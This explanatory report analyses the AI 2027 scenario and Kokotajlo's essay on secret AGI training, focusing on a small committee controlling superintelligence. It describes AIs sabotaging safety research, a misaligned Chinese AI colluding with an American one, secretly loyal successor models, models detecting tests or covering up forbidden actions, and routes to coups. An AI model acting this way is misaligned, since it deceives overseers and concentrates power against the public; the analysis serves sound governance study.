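# Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project on secret AGI development and control of superintelligence by a small committee

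## What is AI 2027, and how does its committee come to control superintelligence?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to about 2030, as it automates its own research and builds machines far more capable than any person. In one of the two endings, the machines kill almost everyone. In the other, people keep control of the machines, but that control belongs to a committee of ten to twenty company executives and government officials, including the President. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the members ever give up that control.

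Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and superintelligence means an AI much better than the best human at every one of them. An AI is aligned if it has the goals and constraints its developers intended, regardless of whose interests those goals serve. An AI that faithfully carried out a tyrant's wishes would be perfectly aligned if the tyrant had built it. Developers write the intended goals, rules and chain of command in a document that AI 2027 calls the Spec. OpenAI has such a document, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A company can train a model to follow its Spec but, as Kokotajlo and colleagues stress, it cannot yet check whether the training worked.

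### Kokotajlo and his co-authors

Kokotajlo was a doctoral candidate in philosophy before he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned in April 2024, and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his online explanation that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* estimates that this put about $2 million of his equity at risk. He seems to have kept the equity, though some accounts, including the one 80,000 Hours gave when it interviewed him on its podcast, say he forfeited it. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reported the chief executive's statement that OpenAI had never enforced the clause, and Sizzltek wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* records that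 Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his vested equity. That June he joined other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter asking for a "right to warn", meaning protection for staff who speak up about the dangers of AI, as an employee does at a pivotal point in his scenario.

Four people wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the others' material to make it readable.

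Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* by working forward from the present, one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and they started over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the ending in which everyone dies, because it seemed the most plausible to them. Then they returned to the same branching point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. Their stated aim is predictive accuracy, and they warn in notes attached to the story that neither ending is a recommendation. They do think slowing down is better than racing, but they call the happier ending a way to muddle through, one that needs luck, optimistic assumptions about alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They later set out what they would like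 to happen in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, from August 2021, which correctly predicted AIs that reason step by step in text, sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Those predictions concerned trends in technology and trade policy, whereas nobody has a track record in predicting how presidents and executives would divide up control of a superintelligence. The committee also appears late in 2027, well past the point at which AI 2027 says its forecast becomes much less certain. (In November 2025 the authors added a reminder that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were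 somewhat later.) The committee is therefore best read as a worked example of one way that existing law and ordinary motives could put a superintelligence in a few hands, and readers can judge whether each step is believable.

### From a closed project to a committee

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2, which its safety team thinks might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to use Agent-2 for its own research. Knowledge of the model's full abilities stays inside a silo of 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials, all from the executive branch, according to a footnote. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment. The silo also contains Chinese spies, so the secrecy is more effective at keeping information from the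 American public than from the Chinese government.

OpenBrain briefs the White House but not Congress because, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop the company. In a footnote, they dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. The last reason is a little circular, since Congress is out of the loop because no one informs it. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute remains uninformed. In May, some staff who sympathise with AI safety are pushed out under new security clearance rules because of fears that they might blow the whistle.

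By September the company's strongest internal model is Agent-4. Weaker models and probes of its internal activity reveal signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and the alignment team writes a memo, which someone leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The public learns from the article both that Agent-4 exists and that it may be out of control. Congress issues subpoenas, allied governments protest, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

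By now the White House is also worried, among other things, that a private company is becoming too powerful. It responds by amending the flexible procurement agreement under which the Defense Department has bought services from OpenBrain since 2026. The amendment creates an Oversight Committee on which several government employees sit with the company's leaders. The committee that will control superintelligence is therefore created by a procurement contract, without a statute from Congress, and AI 2027 mentions no confirmation hearings, fixed terms or duty to report to anyone. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. It then tells the public that the company had been out of control and that the government has now established the oversight it needed.

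The committee's first big decision is what to do with Agent-4. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of the model. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is two months behind. The story then splits into two branches. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on, and by 2030 humanity is dead. In the other, it votes 6 to 4 to slow down. The branches differ by the votes of two members, whom the public did not choose for the task.

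Slowing down costs OpenBrain its lead. To protect what remains, in November 2027 the President turns to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He uses it to shut down, in effect, the AGI projects of the five next American companies and to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power goes from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. (American firms hold about 70% altogether, but the rest sits in small clusters or does work that nobody wants to interrupt.)

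This ought to produce years of lawsuits. AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the other chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might buy them off. In the scenario, it does. The rival leaders forgo lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The drawback is that the rivals now share in OpenBrain's power, which gives them less reason to complain about it. They understood the technology, and in July they were lobbying for immediate regulation to slow the company down.

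### The committee's two rules

An aligned superintelligence would follow human orders, and the committee members begin to wonder whose orders it would follow. The Spec is vague, but its chain of command seems to end with OpenBrain's leadership. A few members fantasise about taking over the world, though they justify it to themselves in other terms. An executive reasons that the President will eventually demand AIs loyal to him personally, so someone should act first, while the President reasons that nobody voted for the chief executive. This worry predates the scenario. AI 2027 cites a real email, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told both men that the company's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship".

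The quietest way to take control is through a secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve everyone it works for but is actually loyal to one person or a small group. A chief executive could create one through rank alone. If the Spec tells the AIs to obey him, he can order them to build successors that obey only him and conceal the fact. AI 2027 says this would probably be legal, in which case even AIs that scrupulously respect the law might do it.

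The committee adopts two rules to prevent this. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and the members amend the Spec to say that AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. According to a footnote, the committee's formal decisions outrank the orders of any single project leader, and a leader's orders outrank those of everyone else on the project. The AIs should therefore refuse if a chief executive asks for a successor AI that is personally loyal to the executive.

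AI 2027 doesn't define "sign-off from the full committee." If it means unanimity, a single member can block a seizure of power, but can also block an amendment that would put Congress in charge. If a majority is enough, as it was for the vote on Agent-4, then a majority can remove the minority from the chain of command. Under either rule, a united committee can put whatever it likes into the Spec.

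The rule also has a technical gap. When the committee adopts it, OpenBrain has just gone back to models that reason in readable English, which makes secret loyalties much harder to hide. But by February 2028 the company has Safer-3, whose reasoning humans can no longer follow on their own, and in April it has Safer-4, a superintelligence that Safer-3 designed. AIs write most of Safer-4's safety case, the evidence-based argument that it is safe to use. If someone inserted a backdoor at that stage, humans would have to rely on other AIs to find it.

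The other rule lets every committee member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of all use of the models. It is meant to stop members from using superintelligence to plot against each other, and it seems well suited to that, since anyone who asks for a plan to oust a colleague leaves a transcript the colleague can find. But by early 2028 OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, which produces more logs than anyone can read. The members will have to rely on their AI assistants to tell them what the logs contain, and those assistants presumably come from the same project.

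The log rule also exempts consumer data, to protect privacy. AI 2027 treats the exemption as harmless because consumers have no access to the most powerful models. The exemption seems riskier after May 2028, when the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman. A committee member could then perhaps use an ordinary account to plot in private, unless the model refused to help.

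Neither rule guards against the members plotting together. The rules make rivals watch each other, which gives outsiders some protection, because a member who loses an argument can go to the press with evidence from the logs. But that protection lasts only while the members disagree. No court or legislature can read the logs or veto a change to the Spec. Voters can replace the President, who holds one seat, and through him perhaps some of the officials, but they have no power over the executives. If concentration of power means that a small group can impose its will on everyone else without effective checks, the committee comes very close to it, however carefully its members are balanced against one another. The summary of AI 2027 heads this part of the story "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

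The members notice the problem. In the spring of 2028, they discuss with Safer-3 whether the Spec could give equal weight to everyone's interests, whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself. They mostly put these questions off because they have more pressing business.

### The 2028 election

Some of that business is the presidential election, in which the Vice President is running to succeed the President. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee members back different candidates, and the log rule prevents any of them from consulting it in secret. Some argue that the sitting government should be free to ask the AI which policies people want, because that would also benefit the public. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. In March the committee settles on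 equal access for the two major parties. *AI 2027* attributes this decision to the idealism of some members and to the unspoken threat that somebody would leak. The committee expects Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if it picks the winner.

The fair election is the best evidence in the story that the committee's internal balance can benefit outsiders. But the President and several of his allies sit on the committee, and few supporters of the opposition do, so the election stays fair only because enough members vote to keep it fair. They could presumably decide differently for the next election.

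The candidates also don't compete on quite equal terms. In May 2028, the smaller version of Safer-4 is released to the public with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. A footnote adds that the public does not know about these instructions. AI is the first thing on voters' minds that year, and the Vice President, whose administration oversaw its development, celebrates the release in the speech accepting his party's nomination. AI 2027 attributes his recovery in the polls to other things, chiefly a treaty with China, a slower arms build-up and greater openness from the administration. But symmetric access is hard to reconcile with a superhuman persuader promoting one side's version of events on the most important issue of the campaign. AI 2027 does not identify who wrote the instructions. If they counted as a change to the Spec, the full committee must have approved them.

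At town halls in September, voters ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President refers vaguely to a group of technocrats and national security specialists who understand how Safer-4 works. His answer does not make clear that the group also includes the President and the heads of the companies that built the technology. His opponent demands more information and says that Congress should be in charge instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. The public is "mostly mollified", and he wins easily in November.

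## Would the committee hand its power back?

After the November 2028 election, the Vice President is about to run the government, but the committee still runs the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this arrangement cannot last, because they expect people to realise eventually how much power the committee has and demand that it return control to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy, in which case it could probably stay in charge indefinitely. They call both outcomes plausible and give no probabilities.

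The argument depends on the public finding out how much power the committee has. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to happen, because intelligence will be so cheap by then that ordinary people could have an AI investigate who governs them. The committee could prevent it by letting the public use only AIs that hide this. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would count a permanent web of lies like that as subverting democracy. By this standard, AI 2027's description of 2029 is worrying. Everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". AI 2027 does not list the topics. They may be things like bioweapons, but if the committee is one of them, it has gone a long way towards choosing to keep its power. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, and the AI's skill at public relations "smooths over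 a lot of possible dissent".

### Why members might surrender power or keep it

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, the committee gives up its power after its members disagree. Some members may want power to be widely shared, and if they learn that others are plotting against democracy, they can go to the press or to Congress. Congress would probably then demand control of the AIs. It could do little against a united committee, because by then the AIs work throughout government, industry and the military. But if the committee is split, neither side can use all the AIs, and Congress has real influence. Members who would have gone along with a plot in private may also be unwilling to defend it in public. Once Congress has control, more people share it, and more of them are likely to care about outsiders. If some legislators tried to keep control for themselves, others could perhaps delay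 them until the next election, after which control might return fully to the public.

This route needs some goodwill, but a couple of members with a conscience might supply enough. It depends mostly on the members being divided and their secrets coming out. Members who get on well are less likely to give up power, and a committee that was united and kept its secrets could stay in power even if several members felt uneasy about it.

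Ambition is the obvious reason to keep control. Some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing power and would fight democracy if they expected to win. They could purge or overrule colleagues who objected, or buy them off with smaller concessions. Other members may be afraid. People who have risen to the top have often done something illegal or unethical on the way, and if power were widely shared, somebody's superintelligent investigator might find it. (An amnesty might remove this motive, at an obvious cost to justice.)

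Superintelligence would also make it unusually easy to seize power. It could find strategies with very little risk of failure, including bloodless ones and ones that kept up the appearance of democracy while the AI steered public opinion as the committee wished. In the story, the American and Chinese AIs carry out a bloodless coup in China around 2030, after years of planning. Democratic elections follow, and the story presents this as good news, but such AIs could presumably carry out a coup in the United States too.

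Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the main struggle to be over in 2028, because Safer-4 could already foresee all of this. By 2030 the members probably know whether their grip on power is secure, even if outsiders can't tell. That timing fits poorly with the account of surrender, which depends on the press and Congress. In the story's 2028, no member goes public, and voters accept the Vice President's vague answer about who controls the AIs. Perhaps the members agree in private to step down later, but that year's events look more like the start of keeping power than of losing it. Rodriguez and Cox's 2026 summary of the scenario described this ending as an "irreversible concentration of power", which goes further than the original text but is an understandable reading.

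### Routes to a power grab

Someone who controlled the AIs could take over a country by force or by politics. They could use force once an army of AI-piloted drones and robots was stronger than the human military, because it would no longer matter what soldiers were willing to fight for. In politics, they could use better advice than anyone else has to win each negotiation and campaign, while denying the same help to competitors.

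To do either, a plotter must first control the AIs, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One is to use a formal position to openly claim the top of the chain of command. A President could argue that military AIs must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If developers had trained the AIs thoroughly to follow orders but only half-heartedly to follow the law, the AIs might obey any order that was not flagrantly illegal. The other way is to make AIs secretly loyal to the plotter. Each generation could build that loyalty into the next until the loyal systems were everywhere.

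A chief executive can also turn formal position into secret loyalty by ordering successor AIs that are personally loyal. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to changing an institution's hiring process to select loyalists. AIs could be more reliably loyal than any human recruit, and the change could happen on a server that no human is fully watching. Other people can refuse an open claim to command or challenge it in court, but they can't do either if they don't know about the secret loyalty that replaced it.

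In November 2027, several things hold the would-be plotters back. Some have scruples. Others worry that their allies will lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs will betray them. They would also rather not deceive the alignment team, which is trying to save their lives. By April 2028, some of these obstacles are weaker. The human alignment researchers can no longer keep up with the AIs, so they are less of an obstacle to a plotter. A plotter also needs fewer allies, because AIs can do their work.

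The disappearing need for allies is central to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that the scenario links to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published it in April 2025 at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AIs that are openly loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could build in secret loyalties. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.

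Exclusive access is the danger that fits the committee best, though AI 2027 discusses it less than secret loyalty. It requires no hidden tampering. Since the project absorbed its American rivals, the members have been able to get better advice than anyone else in the country, even if every AI follows the Spec exactly.

### Countermeasures

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think a power grab is inevitable. If developers can align an AI to a person, they can very likely also align it to the rule of law. Developers could test military AIs extensively to make sure they would not help with a coup. In a constitutional crisis where the law was unclear, such AIs could follow their best interpretation of it or stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. Research AIs could refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future AIs. For AIs that give political advice, Kokotajlo and colleagues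 suggest publishing the principles behind the advice, sharing some capabilities with broad groups so that no faction has much better ones, and allowing the most powerful uses only when many people are monitoring them.

The committee adopts some of this through its rules on shared logs and changes to the Spec, but it shares much less than it could, since the public gets only the smaller version of Safer-4. Training AIs to obey the law would help against an openly illegal coup, but not against a secret loyalty that broke no law. Having AIs stand aside in a crisis protects democracy only while the human military is stronger than the robots.

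The Forethought report also recommends auditing AIs for secret loyalties and increasing government oversight of AI projects. It advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised developer cannot control all of those systems. In AI 2027, the President instead merges the suppliers into one.

Some safeguards could work inside a merged project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal audits that go beyond normal government oversight, and a team that prepares for crises including "internal power grabs". These could catch one ambitious official, but they would probably be much weaker against the people who run the project, who could replace the auditors.

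### Would anyone expose a plot?

This calculation is an illustration invented for this report. Suppose n people know about a plot, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The probability that they all keep quiet is 0.9^n, which is 73% for 3 people, 35% for 10 and 12% for 20, the committee's maximum size. On these assumptions, a plot involving the whole committee would probably come out, and the staff who can read the logs would make exposure even more likely.

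But plotters choose whom to tell, so the people who know about a plot are not a random sample, and they do not act independently. If the plotters found ten people who each had a 1% chance of talking, the secret would have about a 90% chance of surviving. They could also purge doubters before telling them anything important. And if AIs do most of the work, n might fall to two or three, or even one. Adding members to the committee therefore helps less than the formula suggests, unless the plotters need those members or cannot hide the plot from them. With very few people involved, a lot depends on whether the AIs would refuse.

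Exposure must also lead to action. In a July 2025 forum discussion titled *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said that many people would like to avoid a world in which the President and the executives of one or two companies become "a junta or Oversight Committee". Outside experts could list the ten best ways to prevent this, and he thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was doing none of them. Yet there was no outcry, and he doubted that one would work. Finnveden replied that a few non-profits would indeed achieve little, but that pressure from the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a substantial effect, which Kokotajlo accepted.

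A transcript of members planning a coup might unite the public in that way. A committee that kept postponing the handover would be much harder to catch, because it could cite China or the speed of events as a reason for each delay. The Vice President already argues like this in September 2028, when he tells voters that Congress would be too slow.

### Does control of the best AI mean control of everything?

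The argument so far assumes that whoever controls the leading AI can overpower everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He mainly criticises the ending in which AI kills everyone, but his objection also applies to the committee. He argues that the scenario greatly increases the leading side's abilities while leaving everyone else's roughly the same. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that stop a bioweapon from spreading. He also expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use excellent bug-finding AIs to fix their software before releasing it. Against superhuman persuasion, he wants each person to have a loyal AI running on their own device, which could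 help even if it were slightly weaker than the persuader.

Buterin's points about persuasion and policing matter more here than the air filters, because a committee that wants to rule people has little reason to release a plague. He says his defences work only if the leading AI does not control the flow of information or the local authorities who run physical security, and cannot immediately hack everyone's defences. Ten or twenty people would struggle to take over a country that met these conditions. The America of AI 2027 seems unlikely to meet them, since the public's AI adviser comes from the committee's project.

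Kokotajlo replied that power will have become too concentrated by the time anyone needs the defences. In the slowdown ending, the American companies merge, so no independent American company remains to build them. He also thought a six-month lead would probably be too big for a rival to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected aligning it to delay that company by more than three months.

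Whether a six-month lead is decisive depends on the kind of growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases, and after a sudden enough leap the leader could take over. AI 2027 assumes that growth accelerates. In February 2028, Safer-3 makes research 200 times faster, so six months would contain a century of progress at the human pace, if the research did not run into diminishing returns first. (The authors expect that it would.)

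Davidson answered Kokotajlo that a six-month delay seems manageable, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. He took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging everything into one AGI project. AI 2027's timetable partly supports him. In May 2028 the robot army is still much smaller than the human armies, although its technology is far more advanced. If the struggle within the committee is settled that year, the winners may still depend on human soldiers, who could refuse their orders. The winners would then have to rely on persuasion or wait for factories to build more robots.

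Rivals also help only if they don't collude with the committee. In July 2028 the Chinese model DeepCent-2, which is secretly misaligned, offers to betray China to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree to design a new AI to enforce their deal, and hardware that can run only that AI. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while the public celebrates a decoy treaty. The committee is then colluding with its only serious foreign competitor. In the forum discussion, Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably collude like this. Davidson was less pessimistic, because one of them might prefer to expose the others and make a deal with humans.

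Buterin and Kokotajlo are closer than their exchange might suggest. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead, such as the one AI 2027 predicts. Kokotajlo agrees that building a single aligned hegemon is not the only path forward. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will manage to prevent a hegemon. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive AIs in time.

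Kokotajlo does not want the committee either. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he warned that the slowdown ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. He said that even if researchers solved alignment, between one and 100 people might choose the values of the few AIs that decided almost everything. Whoever controls those AIs "does not need humans", so the public could not force a handover by refusing to work or fight.

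He described two ways to spread the power. Millions of people could each own a little computing power and develop AI gradually, but he thought this unlikely without international coordination, because huge data centres have such large advantages. He thought it more realistic to keep a few powerful AIs and let everyone vote on their values, which might then include rights for all humans and a share of the profits. He put the chance of a future with such democratic processes and verified international agreements at roughly 25–30%. Axios reported that the group's later plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. A vote on the AIs' values would have to come before any committee had secure control, because members who already had it could ignore the result.

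## Why does Kokotajlo call training AGI in secret unsafe and unethical?

Voters can demand a say over the most powerful AIs only if they know that those AIs exist and what they can do. Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay he published in April 2025 after a year in his drafts, that by default they won't know. His argument goes roughly like this:

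1. Some company may well train AGI before the end of the decade.
2. By default, the company will keep it secret for some months.
3. A few dozen people will therefore judge whether the AGI is aligned, and a similarly small group will decide what to do about their findings.
4. That group will probably end up trusting a misaligned system.
5. If the system does turn out to be aligned, the group will have unprecedented power.

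So the public is in danger whether or not the alignment work succeeds. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all of this but is more confident in it than in any particular policy.

### How close is AGI?

In a 2025 footnote, Kokotajlo defended his first step partly by arguing that forecasts based on computing power had worked surprisingly well. He has since shortened his own forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up its AI ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. At the end of September, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate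 the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

That figure was out of date six weeks later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This isn't quite AGI, because such an AI could still be mediocre at other work, such as law. They gave a 35–65% chance that AIs would beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

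The forecast moved by about a year in six weeks, mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly due to AI. That estimate is rather uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), however, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at only about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%.

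Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much slower transition than Kokotajlo does. The two discussed their forecasts in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and likely that a large acceleration would follow. Erdil doubts that AIs could keep improving themselves for long with fixed computing power and data. He gave a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, they would do so fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040.

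Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy doesn't depend on his dates being right. Even by Erdil's estimates, there is a serious chance of an enormous change within three years, so it would be sensible to decide beforehand who gets to know about it. Patel reports that the two men agreed society needs a plan in either case.

### How long would it stay secret?

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a company gaining a new capability and announcing it. He expected leaders to lengthen the gap once they had AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. AGI would also make secrets easier to keep, since it could do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

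Kokotajlo thinks even a company leader who wanted to seize power would tell the President, because a President who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. One who already knew, and believed that secrecy kept the technology from China, would see the whistleblower as a traitor and could help discredit them. But the President couldn't evaluate a safety case himself, and every outside expert he consulted would be another possible leak. Kokotajlo allows that AGI might need to learn from millions of customers, which would be hard to conceal, and writes that it would be "great" if he were wrong about this.

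Events in 2026 fit this picture only partly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, was secret for only a few weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February. Fortune (2026) revealed the model on 26 March, after Anthropic left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. On 7 April Anthropic published more than 200 pages about the model but decided not to make it generally available, so the public knew about its abilities without being able to use it. This full announcement came six weeks after the first internal use, well short of three months, although some of the abilities must have existed earlier, during training.

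By November the situation looked more like the one Kokotajlo had predicted. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. These models were not exactly secret, however, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

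The existence of a powerful model seems hard to hide. Test results and safety problems are easier to hide, and Kokotajlo's argument depends mostly on those, because nobody can judge whether a model is aligned from a mathematical proof. Many employees doubt that anyone can release the models safely. This motive for holding them back differs from the ones he emphasised and is more respectable than fear of regulators, but holding them back would still leave the strongest AIs with the people who built them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

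A gap of a few months also matters more as research gets faster. If progress is running at twice its historical rate, three to nine months now bring as much progress as six to eighteen months used to.

### Who would decide whether to trust it?

Kokotajlo expects a small company team to check the AGI, while company leaders and a few officials decide which of the team's warnings to take seriously. In a footnote, he imagines them deciding whether the AIs should alert the public if their developers become corrupt, and whose side the AIs should take if the company and the government disagree. They would also have to decide whether the company should spend a lot of time and money redesigning a probably harmless system so that people can monitor its thoughts.

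He worries most about alignment failures that lead an AI to hide them. Developers can find and fix an ordinary fault, but a single hidden one could be catastrophic in an AI that is more capable than its developers and has access to their systems. He expects hurried, automated research to produce at least a few hidden failures. He compares AGI with rocketry. SpaceX understands the physics of its rockets very well, yet they still explode in tests. AI developers have no comparable laws that connect a model's training to the goals it ends up with. If anything, the comparison understates the danger of AI, because an explosion shows engineers that something is wrong.

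Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, which may exaggerate the benefit. He told the Senate that AIs increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal very little about their behaviour elsewhere. Ten thousand outside researchers running the same tests would have the same difficulty as ten insiders. Outsiders would probably be more useful for finding flaws in the company's reasoning and pointing them out when insiders had reasons to keep quiet. One reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* adds that an AI with something to hide would want few people studying it, and might tempt its developers to break earlier promises of openness.

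The Mythos Preview documents give some support to the worry about small teams. Anthropic's staff reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and overestimating how reliably it could monitor models' written reasoning. It had also seen rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to cover them up. But Anthropic found and published these problems itself, and it had given the model to outside testers, including government organisations.

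Insiders in 2026 don't seem complacent either, since many think their own models are too dangerous to release. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. This suggests the problem may lie more with the people who receive warnings than with those who look for faults.

### How likely did he think misalignment was?

In another footnote, Kokotajlo lists five types of misalignment. An AI might have the wrong goals (Type 1), have the right goals but lose them when circumstances change (Type 2), or understand them differently from its creators (Type 3). It might also have exactly the goals its creators intended, but those goals might turn out to have catastrophic side effects (Type 4) or to reflect the creators' own selfishness and recklessness (Type 5). He calls an AI "fully aligned" only if it avoids all five, so having the intended goals is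 not enough. Type 5 is as much a concern about power as about safety.

He then gives probabilities that he says he would offer only if forced to guess: 35% for Type 0, 15% each for Types 1 and 2, 5% each for Types 3, 4 and 5, and 15% for Type 6. His list of types has no Type 0 or Type 6, and the numbers add up to 95%. Whichever number he meant for full alignment, it is at most 35%, so he evidently thought misalignment more likely than not, though we can't infer anything more precise.

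### Is secrecy wrong in itself?

The essay is almost entirely about two bad consequences, losing control of AI and concentrating power. Apart from the title, the word "unethical" appears only in a promise that Kokotajlo would like chief executives to make. He doesn't explain why secrecy would be wrong even if everything turned out well. To conclude that, he needs a further premise. A plausible one, though he doesn't state it, is that people who expose others to a grave risk have a duty to tell them about it and give them some say in whether to take it.

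One of Kokotajlo's examples, the first atomic test, shows what this premise would add. Before the test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did some calculations, argued for a while and concluded, rightly, that it was safe. If the premise is true, they still wronged everyone else on Earth, who shared the risk without knowing about it.

Most people would probably accept the premise only with exceptions. A government at war may hide a weapon because disclosure would put its own citizens in more danger, and a company could use the same excuse for hiding AGI. That excuse fails if secrecy makes AGI more dangerous, so the ethical argument depends on the safety argument. The premise also demands more than Kokotajlo's proposals would deliver. He concedes that although more people would take part in the conversation, the same tiny group would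 still make the decisions, so the public would be informed but have little say.

### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety or was most willing to use AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first.

Kokotajlo now thinks the race is already happening. If rivals are going almost as fast as they can, an announcement won't speed them up much, and he expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He also thinks his earlier view of openness was too simple. A company can tell the public what its AIs can do, and let scientists study them and criticise its safety case, without publishing the weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter the model. He has less faith in good people than he did, because he expects events to be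 chaotic enough that even they will be tempted to abuse their power. And he now thinks there is a real alternative in which power never becomes so concentrated.

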